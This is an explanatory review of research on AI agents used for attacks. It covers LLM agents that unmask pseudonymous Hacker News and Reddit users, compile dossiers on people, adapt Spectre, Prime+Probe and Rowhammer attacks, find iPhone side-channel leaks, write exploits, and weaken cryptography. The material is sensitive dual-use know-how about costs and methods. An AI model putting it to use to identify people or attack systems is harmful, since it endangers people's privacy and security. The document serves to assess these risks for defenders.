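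Nearly half of these people had mentioned just one film in both places, and the attack matched 1.2% of them. It matched 17% of the 241 people who had mentioned ten or more. Language models evidently make better use of what people write, but they can rarely match someone from a single shared film. In a third test, the group split Reddit users' comments by date, leaving a gap of a year, and used whatever the comments revealed. The attack then matched about a third of 5,000 people at 99% precision.

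### Searching the open web

An attacker trying to identify someone usually has no list of candidates, so Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose what to look up next. They gave it descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, again with direct identifiers removed. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others, which means 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

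The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people discussing careers in software, with 90% precision. The researchers think the second group was harder because many of its members wrote about their work without mentioning employers or projects.

The agent's test is closer to real conditions than the matching experiments, but it shows less about why the agent succeeded, because the researchers could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

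### People who had not hidden

The study used only Hacker News users who had published their real identities, because otherwise nobody could have checked the answers. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are probably easier to identify than most. Removing their names from their profiles does not remove other details that someone trying to stay anonymous might have avoided mentioning.

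They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should nevertheless carry over to genuine pseudonymous accounts, so when the attack names somebody, it is likely to be right. Even if the rate does carry over, that conclusion doesn't follow, because precision also depends on the number of right guesses. Suppose the agent could identify only a tenth as many careful users but still made 25 wrong guesses in 338 attempts. It would name about 23 people correctly, and its precision would fall from 90% to 48%.

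One experiment did use text that Anthropic had tried to anonymise. The company had removed some identifying details from interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI before publishing them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists talked about their past research, and it proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers had no list of correct answers, so they judged the matches themselves, accepting nine and rejecting two that contradicted the interviews. They say that the true accuracy cannot be fully verified.

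In October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which also covers other occupations, and could verify 43 matches (3.4%). Lermen and colleagues' proportion was much higher (nine out of 33), probably because published research projects are easier to trace than what most people describe.

Wen and Li then generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so that they could check the models' answers. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. For the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could discard most errors without checking each name. Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that had been identifiable before masking, at least one model could still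 identify the person in 85% of cases.

Wen and Li's test solves the verification problem, but the way they selected subjects made identification easier. They drew subjects from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions, and kept only those with a working web page. Three of the models could name 15% to 28% of the subjects from training alone, without searching. A private person with no web page would be harder to find.

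### When there is nobody to find

Most of Lermen and colleagues' matching tests are closed-world, in that the right person is always among the candidates. A real attacker often can't know whether the owner of an account appears on the list at all. If π is the share of accounts whose owner does, then

precision = π × r ÷ (π × r + π × m + (1 − π) × f),

where r is recall, m is how often the attack picks the wrong person although the right one is present, and f is how often it names somebody when the right person is absent. This is the earlier formula for precision with one more kind of error, m.

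The group estimated all three rates on Reddit accounts, of which about 5,000 had a match and 5,000 had none. They calculated that even if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. They took this as a sign that the attack would work in difficult real settings.

The test was too small to support that claim, and Microsoft's projections for chatbot traffic have the same problem. Even if the attack raised no false alarms on 5,000 accounts, its true false-alarm rate could be around 1 in 1,700. At that rate, precision at 9% recall would be about 1.5%.

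Lermen and colleagues note that their estimates vary widely when matches are so rare. This uncertainty matters much less to an attacker whose list has a larger share of accounts with matches. If one account in ten had a match, the same false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 94%, ignoring errors of the other kind.

### Greater ability or lower cost

Language models could make re-identification feasible either by doing something nobody could do before or by doing investigators' existing work at lower cost. Lermen and colleagues mostly take the second view, writing that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise. But they also conclude that many of their attacks would previously have been impossible, because the data was unstructured.

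The two statements compare language models with different things. Language models can use ordinary prose, which older software could not. Their main advantage over a human investigator is lower cost, but a large enough difference in cost changes what an attacker can attempt. An investigator could judge whether one LinkedIn page and one Hacker News account belong to the same person, but the main experiment involved about 88 million such pairs.

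Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, compared agents with older software on the task for which it was designed. They repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers, giving each method the same few ratings with errors added. The classical method has two figures because the researchers ran it with two settings. The table shows how often each method found the right subscriber:

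| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% and 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% and 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% and 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% and 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With six or eight ratings, the classical method left little room for improvement. The agents' advantage was that they saved labour, because they worked from general instructions in plain English, whereas specialists had designed the classical method for this kind of data. With only two ratings, GPT-5 did clearly better than the classical method, which suggests greater ability. Claude 4.5 did no better than the classical method, and its results varied widely between groups of subscribers.

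Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories from a collection that AOL released in 2006, and could confirm the names it found for ten of them. They had chosen these 40 from about 1.6 million because the searches repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so one in four is not an estimate of the success rate for search histories in general.

None of these experiments had people attempt the same task, so Lermen and colleagues' claim that their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours is an estimate. In December 2026, several of the same researchers published a direct comparison, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). They asked an agent and professional investigators intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers. Unlike unmasking an account, this task starts with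 a person and looks for facts, but it requires much of the same searching and checking.

The agent matched the professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), gives the paper's detailed figures. Three investigators, who could use AI, spent about four hours on each case and scored 55% on average, at a cost of $284. The agent reached 55% for $16 and 78% for $70. The investigators might also have done better with more time, so the agent's higher score does not show that it could find things they couldn't. The comparison covered only seven volunteers and 88 questions, and excluded interviews and visits, which are part of an investigator's normal work.

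Paleka and colleagues write that privacy online "has always been protected by cost", because most people were never worth investigating. Their agent compiled full dossiers for about $100 each. Volunteers estimated that the same research would take a person a median of 30 hours, or about $2,200 at investigators' rates.

The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, but 爱范儿 reports that 97% found at least one error. In one case, the agent concluded that a family cat with a Facebook account was the volunteer's sister. The volunteers could spot such mistakes at once, but a stranger would have to check the facts, and the $100 does not cover that work.

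## Language-model agents in place of specialist labour

Attacking a processor's internals takes rarer skills than investigating a person online. In 2026 several groups tested whether language-model agents could supply some of those skills. The agents could write programs, run them and learn from the results.

### Why so few people could repeat the attacks

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs on the same machine often share. One program can therefore learn what another is doing by timing its own use of the cache. Researchers had demonstrated the best-known version of this attack, Prime+Probe, by 2006. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, exploits the way processors guess what a program will do next and work ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of them remain in the cache and can reveal secrets. Rowhammer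 attacks memory chips by repeatedly reading one row of memory cells, which can disturb neighbouring rows and change the data in them.

Working code for most well-known processor attacks is public. But *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that each example is written for a particular processor and victim program. To use it elsewhere, an expert has to measure the new processor's timing and sometimes reorganise the attack.

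Processors can behave differently even when they run the same software. In 2018 the foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for processors, stated that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on commercial RISC-V processors and concluded that defences need testing on each processor.

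Specialists also have trouble repeating one another's work. In a review that excluded papers solely about Spectre-type attacks, Fayolle and colleagues found an average of 5.72 evaluation flaws per paper, from a list of 19. They note that researchers may have to rebuild earlier attacks themselves to compare a new one with them, which earns them little credit. Cojocar and Leong (2026), in *Rowhammer*, name five academic papers on memory attacks whose results Intel recently worked to reproduce.

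An agent could save an attacker the work of repeating a published attack on the same kind of target, adapting it to a different kind, or discovering a leak or flaw that nobody has published. An agent that repeats or adapts an old attack can make it feasible, whereas one that discovers a leak or flaw adds a new attack.

### Repeating known software attacks

Agents' ability to reproduce known flaws is easiest to measure on ordinary software, because public databases describe many thousands of them. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents working without human help reproduced 56 of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The average cost was $4.00 per flaw attempted, or about $7 per success.

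*FORGE* (2026) cites an earlier system that reproduced 51% of 841 known flaws, at $2.77 each. Of that system's roughly 410 failures, 110 occurred while it was setting up the vulnerable software and 198 when it reached a time or cost limit, so a larger budget might have raised the success rate. *NICE* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.73 per flaw with an inexpensive model, and that an unfinished attempt can still give a person a substantial first draft.

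These figures are for software flaws, where a mistake in the code already provides most of what an attacker needs. Processor attacks are harder to get right, because a program can contain every necessary part and still leak nothing if two steps are in the wrong order.

### Adapting processor attacks

Dipta and colleagues wanted people to be able to test their own systems without hiring an expert. They chose Spectre and Prime+Probe, two attacks that had long been public, and ran all their tests on three real processors they controlled, made by or based on designs from AMD, Intel and ARM.

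Without specialist guidance, the language models mostly failed. GPT-4o produced a working Spectre demonstration in 2 of 10 attempts and the other two models in none. No model produced a working version of Prime+Probe. With guidance, the results on the AMD processor were:

| Model | Spectre: successful runs | Spectre: cost per run | Prime+Probe: successful runs | Prime+Probe: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
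| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 of 10 | $3.01 | 7 of 10 | $1.57 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 10 | $2.30 | 7 of 10 | $1.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 of 10 | $1.25 | 8 of 10 | $1.22 |

A working demonstration cost about $1.50 to $3.80, including failed runs. The runs took four to seven minutes on average. The $1.25 runs took nearly six minutes, although the figure in the paper's summary is under four.

Success rates on the Intel and ARM processors were similar, from 60% to 100%. The group also tested five variants of the victim program that the reference Spectre attack could not handle without modification. The models succeeded in 40% to 80% of these runs, which is good evidence that they could adapt an attack rather than merely copy one.

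The prices exclude preparation, however. Dipta and colleagues first supplied working reference attacks with each component labelled, which the system used to write guidance on whatever a model had got wrong. An expert then had to correct five of the eight guidance documents for GPT-4o's Spectre attack and one of Qwen3-Coder's six, but none of Claude's. In a separate test on the ARM processor, Qwen3-Coder never succeeded without this guidance, even though it could run and revise its code. Adding only the guidance raised its success rate to 50%.

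Someone has to do this preparation only once for each attack and model, so later users would pay just a few dollars. But guidance written for one model worked much less well for another. The three models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need less guidance.

The definition of success was also lenient. A Spectre run succeeded if it recovered at least half of a secret that the researchers had planted. A Prime+Probe run only had to produce a timing difference of at least five clock cycles, which shows that a leak exists but doesn't extract any data. That may be enough for someone checking whether a machine is vulnerable, but an attacker would still have to turn the timing difference into useful information.

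Dipta and colleagues argue on similar grounds that their work helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would have much more to do before they could use the results. But they expect malware developers to use language models for such attacks in future. Their argument depends on how much work remains for attackers, which is likely to shrink as models improve.

### Measuring an unfamiliar processor

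Before adapting an attack to a new processor, a specialist often has to work out how the processor behaves, since manufacturers do not publish every detail. Lyu and colleagues gave this task to agents in November 2026. People wrote 26 questions about processor behaviour relevant to Spectre-type attacks, and the agents answered them by running experiments. The agents measured properties but did not build attacks, because the aim was to help defenders assess vulnerabilities and test protections.

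On one real processor, the agents answered correctly in 81.3% of single attempts, counting only the 16 questions whose answers the researchers could check. On a simulated processor, the figure was 83.0% over 20 questions. The simulated result is stronger evidence of the agents' ability because the researchers varied the simulator's settings and hid them from the agents. Details of the real processor were public, so the model's training data might have included some of them.

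Lyu and colleagues also report that at least one of five attempts was right for 93.8% of the questions on the real processor and for all of them on the simulator. These figures matter less to someone studying an unknown processor, who has no known answers to show which attempt is right. The group also ran its agents on a second commercial processor, but published information did not provide a similar set of answers for scoring them.

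### An agent at the measuring bench

In *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026) had an agent analyse a chip's power use. The agent chose and ran the analysis, unlike the neural networks that extract keys from such measurements.

The target was a real test board running a version of the AES cipher that performs many steps at once, which makes the signal from any one step hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers supplied the board and the cipher design. The agent first tried correlation power analysis, the standard method, but found a correlation of only about 0.11, too weak to be statistically significant. It then used another kind of analysis and obtained correlations above 0.318 for all 16 bytes of the cipher's internal state.

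This is adaptation, because the agent fitted a technique that had long been public to an awkward target. However, finding a correlation falls short of recovering the key. The failure of one standard method also doesn't show how a specialist would have done, since a specialist would also try other methods. Gurram and colleagues conclude from the result that designers should not rely on this kind of noise alone to protect a chip.

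### Secrecy as a defence for memory

Memory manufacturers keep their protections secret, which is another obstacle for attackers. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues write in *Stop! Hammer time* that manufacturers reveal little about how their chips prevent Rowhammer, and that researchers have bypassed protections the manufacturers said would work. Secrecy also hinders defenders. Cojocar and Leong write that outsiders struggle to check protections built entirely into a memory chip, which is partly why newer designs share the work with the processor's memory controller.

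An attacker who doesn't know how a defence is designed has to learn by experiment, which used to take a great deal of expert time. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026) tested whether secrecy still helps when agents do the experimenting. They supplied seven defences and set the agents three goals: to change stored data, to trigger as much protective activity as possible, and to delay the memory controller as much as possible. The agents achieved these goals whether they had full, partial or no information about the design.

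The seven defences were "underprovisioned", meaning too weak for the job, so each had a weakness to find. That makes them a suitable test of secrecy, which matters only when there is a weakness to hide, but the result does not show that agents can defeat a sound defence. Rowhammer itself was already public, and the agents adapted it to particular protections. Saroiu and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should stop counting secrecy as a layer of defence. Secrecy might still delay an attacker, although a delay matters less when the attacker's time costs little.

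Automated tools that don't use language models can also find weaknesses in memory defences. *AutoPRAC* (Qu and Saileshwar, 2026) used model checking, which systematically explores a design's possible states, to test defences before they are built, and found an unreported flaw in a leading published design. But model checking requires someone to describe the defence in full, whereas some of Saroiu and colleagues' agents had no description to work from.

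### Discovering new leaks on phones

Apps on an iPhone cannot read one another's data, but they can get general information about the phone from the operating system. Earlier researchers had found, by hand or by searching documentation for keywords, that some of this information reveals which app or website a person is using. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such leaks, hoping to replace fixing them one by one with regular auditing.

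Their system found 39 leaks that nobody had reported. They tested these on real phones, with 100 popular apps and 100 popular websites:

| Leaks used | App identified correctly | Website identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| New leaks only | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| New and old leaks available | 98.1% | 96.7% |

The agents' main contribution was finding more leaks, since the earlier attack was already accurate. Even if Apple had blocked every previously published leak, an attacker using the new ones would have done about as well as before. However, the tests were closed-world.

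Xu and colleagues paid $0.22 in model fees for each batch of ten proposed leaks, and eight batches produced all 39 leaks, so the search cost less than $2. The system also looked for activities that a spy might want to detect inside an app, such as health tracking, which cost $1.98 and took nearly an hour per app. In each app the group tested, the new leaks alone distinguished six such activities more than 92% of the time.

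People still installed the apps, prepared accounts and matched activities that the agent had found in Android apps to the same activities on iPhones. They also defined what would count as a usable leak and started the search from 11 published ones. The agents therefore discovered new attacks of a known kind. About half of their proposals failed the system's checks, usually because the proposed leak revealed too little.

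The main tests used older versions of iOS on phones modified to make data collection easier, but the attack itself doesn't need the modification. On a 2026 version, it identified 96.5% of website visits and 82.0% of app launches, though the app figure comes from only 100 recordings. Xu and colleagues triggered all the activity themselves. They reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when the paper was written.

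### Writing exploits for a new flaw

After finding a flaw, an attacker must still write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make its target do something forbidden. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan described giving this job to agents built on the commercial models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The agents attacked QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter, on a test system with modern protections. Heelan supplied the test system, automatic checks of success and a flaw in QuickJS. Another of his agents had found the flaw, so no exploit for it had been published. Across six scenarios, the agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. A typical run cost up to about $30. The successful run on the hardest task took just over three hours and cost about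 $50, or nearly $150 including the other runs Heelan had started in parallel.

Heelan cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so success there does not prove that agents could do the same to a major browser. Heelan also notes that the agents exploited the newly discovered flaw through gaps in the protections that human exploit writers already use. They combined these gaps in new ways but found no new general way around the protections.

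Heelan still concludes that people should prepare for a time when computing budgets limit attackers more than the number of hackers they employ does. He thinks this requires an environment where an agent can try things without human help, and a fast, accurate way to check the results. Exploit writing meets both requirements, as do the processor and phone experiments, in which researchers owned the equipment and a program could measure success.

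Agents are less suited to other parts of an attack. To move through a company's network and stay there unnoticed, an agent must experiment on the victim's own systems, where one mistake may get it detected and removed. Heelan says his experiment provides less information about this kind of work. An attacker with cheap exploit code still needs access to a victim. Someone using the iPhone leaks, for example, must persuade the victim to install an app.

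## Gains without machine learning, and attacks it has not made practical

A list of machine learning's successes leaves out attacks that have become much faster without it and attacks that remain impractical despite years of work with neural networks.

### A faster Spectre attack

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers, often with many customers sharing one process. The company worried that one customer could use Spectre to read another's data, so it denied the programs a precise clock. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) describes an attack that researchers at Graz University of Technology developed to help test this protection. The attack leaked 120 bits an hour, so reading a 256-bit key would have taken just over two hours.

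Even that speed required ideal conditions. The attack needed an outside clock, which the researchers placed on the same machine, and the machine was otherwise idle. A real attacker would also have had to read hundreds or thousands of other bits to find anything interesting. Cloudflare thought the attack was probably too slow to matter, because the contents of memory would change before anyone could read them, but it "did not feel comfortable relying on this argument". It built a defence that moves suspicious programs into separate processes. The defence wrongly flagged about 20 programs out of many thousands, which did little harm because an isolated program still works normally.

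The caution was justified. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, describes research from 2024 and early 2025 in which an attack read up to 12 bits a second with more than 99% accuracy. That is 43,200 bits an hour, or 360 times the earlier rate, and would cut the time to read 10,000 bits from three and a half days to 14 minutes. This probably understates the progress, because the new attack ran on Cloudflare's busy production servers and reached its clock over a network.

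Schwarzl and Pedersen mention no machine learning. They credit better ways to amplify a tiny timing difference, some of which other researchers had published, along with repeated measurements and simple statistics such as a majority vote. Erdeljan and Kuhn's gains in reading screens also came from better signal processing.

The researchers attacked only programs that they controlled, and Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack. Its original defence isolated a program only after the program had finished, which was too late for one that ran for hours. Cloudflare has improved its detection, and in September 2025 it added a hardware barrier between customers' data. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years. Schwarzl and Pedersen caution that the barrier does not fully protect against Spectre.

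### A classifier that worked for another reason

A trained classifier can succeed without its designers knowing why. In 2019 Shusterman and colleagues presented an attack that let a web page in one browser tab identify the site open in another. The page measured how quickly it could read through a large block of memory, and a neural network learned the pattern each site produced. The researchers attributed these patterns to the other site's data displacing the page's own data from the processor's cache, which slowed the page's reads.

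Cook, Drean and colleagues (2022), at MIT, tested that explanation in *There's Always a Bigger Fish*. They removed the memory reading and had the page count as fast as it could. The attack should have failed if the cache had been the main source of information, but it became more accurate, identifying about 96% of visits in a closed world of 100 sites.

The group then changed other possible causes one at a time and recorded what the operating system was doing whenever the counting paused. Nearly all the longer pauses were interrupts, when the processor stops a program to handle something else, such as incoming network data. Loading a website triggers many interrupts, in a pattern that differs between sites.

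Mistaking the cause would prevent researchers from developing effective defences, according to Quality Digest. A designer who blamed the cache, for example, might divide it between programs, which would slow the computer somewhat and leave most of the leak in place. Once Cook and colleagues knew the cause, they could test remedies aimed at it. Generating extra interrupts lowered the attack's accuracy from 96% to 62% but slowed the computer. Making the browser's clock slightly unreliable lowered it to about 1%, no better than guessing among 100 sites.

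The original accuracy figures were correct, so a more careful accuracy test would not have exposed the error. Exposing it took an experiment that removed the supposed cause, like the one in which Asonov and Agrawal cut up a keyboard's plate. The episode also weakens one apparent success for machine learning, because the network seemed to have extracted a faint signal from a noisy cache but got most of its information from a stronger signal that nobody had looked for.

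### Neural networks against ciphers

A classifier trained on a chip's power use can learn from a physical leak, but someone attacking a cipher directly sees only its inputs and outputs, and designers try to make the outputs look random. Nearly correct keys also give little feedback to guide training, because a key with one wrong bit normally decrypts a message to gibberish.

Most ciphers repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Cryptographers measure progress by attacking weakened versions with fewer rounds. In *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning* (2019), Gohr trained networks on a small cipher that has 22 rounds in full. Each network saw pairs of encrypted messages and had to say whether the original messages differed in a particular way or the pair was random. Gohr compared the networks with a conventional statistical method that uses the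 same kind of difference, and guessing would have been right half the time:

| Rounds | Conventional method correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

The networks did better at every length, but each added round brought both methods closer to random guessing. As in attacks on chips, an attacker can combine weak evidence from many messages. Gohr did this to recover the key of an 11-round version in about 2³⁸ operations. The best earlier attack needed about 2⁴⁶, roughly 256 times as many.

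This comparison is fair and shows a real gain for learning from examples. Conventional attacks had already reached 14 rounds, but at about 2⁶³ operations they were barely faster than trying all 2⁶⁴ keys. Neither approach threatened the full cipher, which is much smaller than the ciphers that protect internet traffic.

*A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) showed that Gohr's networks had learned statistical patterns from a few rounds before the output, which the conventional method ignored. The researchers used these patterns to build a method without a neural network that was about as accurate. The networks were useful here mainly because they led specialists to the patterns.

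A second line of research concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, on which much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers depends. The underlying problem, learning with errors, gives an attacker many equations of the form

b = a · s + e (mod q),

where a is a list of known random numbers, s is the secret list, e is a small random error, and mod q means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, anyone could solve for s with school algebra. With them, the problem is very hard if the lists are long.

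In *SALSA* (2022), Wenger, Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict b from a, then used the trained network to recover s. This worked for lists of up to 128 numbers, but only when nearly all the entries of s were 0 and the rest were 1. Successors to SALSA handled longer lists, but the secrets were still this sparse.

Wenger, Saxena and colleagues compared several methods in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024), using the list length and q of the smallest version of Kyber. An improved version of SALSA and a statistical method without a neural network recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. One standard conventional attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours, although it was not designed to exploit sparse secrets.

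A real Kyber secret of that size has 512 entries, of which about 350 are typically nonzero. None of these attacks comes close to recovering one. The statistical method performed similarly, which suggests that the network was not essential to the results on sparse secrets.

### Models that reason about mathematics

In 2026, language models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. They look for mathematical structure, write programs to test their ideas, and can prove results. Although they also learned from examples during training, they don't attack a cipher by fitting a network to its output, so they don't depend on a leak in the data that a classifier could learn.

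| Announced in 2026 | Target | Effect on cryptography in use | Old attack or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | None | New |
| July | AES with 7 of its 10 rounds | Full AES held | New way to attack a long-studied weakened version |
| September | RSA numbers of up to 896 bits | 2048-bit RSA held | Old method, with AI doing the engineering |
| November | 1024-bit RSA | 2048-bit and larger keys held | Cheaper versions of known kinds of attack |
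| November | Structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA held | New |
| December | Reportedly elliptic curves | Weakened by an undisclosed amount | Reportedly new |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents the two July results, which researchers obtained with the model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK was a candidate for a future standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model started from two public keys for HAWK-256, a version set as a challenge, and in a few hours on one server recovered keys that would let an attacker forge signatures. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by another mathematical route. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process.

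The AES result improved on an attack that had been the best known since 2013, but it remains entirely theoretical. The attacker would need to have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack also does not work on the full ten rounds.

### Cheaper attacks on RSA

RSA is an older system for encryption and signatures. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. The best conventional method, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that a team at the company Cognition used its coding agent, Devin, to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in September 2026. The work took about three weeks from the first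 instruction, and the computing cost roughly $400,000. Later that month, another group factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with help from a frontier model.

Both teams kept the existing method and used AI to adapt the software to graphics processors, tune it and manage the computation. The same paper estimates that this made the projects four to eight times faster. AI mainly saved specialist labour, as it did with the processor attacks that agents adapted. The paper puts the cost of factoring a 1024-bit key at about $30 million, which a government could afford, while 2048-bit keys remain out of reach by a factor of about 10¹¹.

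Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA, announced in November, did change the methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents worked with cryptographers to reduce the computation needed to forge signatures and factor keys. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) gives a 3.5-fold reduction in computation and reports that a single forgery required four billion requests. At 1,000 requests a second, those would take 46 days.

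The two RSA results in the table come closest to reviving old attacks. But specialists already considered 1024-bit keys a weak, legacy size, and a 3.5-fold improvement only modestly reduces the effort of an attack that was already possible.

### The lattice results

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results found by an internal research version of Claude. One describes a new attack for quantum computers, and the other three support the security of lattice systems (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Computer-checked versions of the proofs accompany the papers.

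The attack concerns structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make cryptography faster. Kyber (ML-KEM) and the signature standard ML-DSA both rely on them. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical existing attacks essentially ignore this structure. He calls Anthropic's result "a new line of attack" because it exploits the structure.

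Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly than an exponential. If every constant were 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise a cost of n^(log₂ n) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, but a cost of 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

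A panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. The attack's constants are so large that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a scale the panel calls "galactic". The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach.

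The standards also keep n at 256 and increase k to provide more security, whereas the attack's advantage over older methods appears as n becomes very large.

The panel nevertheless expects improvements soon, and considers it an open question whether they will make the standards easier to break. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support and combining systems that depend on different mathematics. Such combinations are already common. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm.

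Anthropic found no better attack for conventional computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. The panel takes this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, but it still counts because the same model found a new attack on a related target. The panel asks AI companies to publish such failures too, including what they tried and how much effort they spent.

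The panel also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's, that run on conventional computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held belief about how hard certain logic problems are, and take slightly less than exponential time. The panel does not say how much computation they would need against the standards.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to speed up their move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. The panel's reason is that a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the older systems still in use than to carry out Anthropic's new attack on lattices.

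### Unpublished weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Another, more immediate reason to hurry came on 2 December, when US officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use, though these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods.

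Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

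The statement does not name the weakened systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's advice that the problem lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic. He thought RSA might still serve as a stopgap. His inference looks sound, because a New York Times report also identifies elliptic curves, as relayed by Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. According to that report, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced the finding in November.

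Neither company has published the attack's cost or the key sizes it affects, so outsiders cannot yet judge how practical it is. It may matter more for systems in use than any of the year's other results. But if the weakness was previously unknown, as the report says, there was no earlier, impractical attack for AI to improve.

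## Evidence of use by real attackers

There appears to be no public record of an attacker using machine learning to recover typing from its sound, read a screen from its emissions, extract a key from a chip or recognise web pages in Tor traffic. Governments have used sound, emissions and traffic timing against real targets, but apparently without machine learning. But criminals routinely use automated services to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites set to tell people from programs.

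### Cipher machines in embassies

In Operation ENGULF, Britain's security service, MI5, worked out the settings of Egyptian cipher machines from the sound the machines made. Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher equipment, dates the operation to 1956, while Picek gives 1965. MI5's task was easier than recovering a whole text from the sound of a keyboard, because it only needed the positions of the machine's rotors.

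From 1960 to 1963, MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ also read messages to and from the French embassy in London, using emanations from the cables of its cipher machines. Britain was then considering joining the European Economic Community for the first time, as Anderson notes in the *Literary Review*, so the messages were worth much effort. Both operations took place decades before anyone published a machine-learning attack on such signals.

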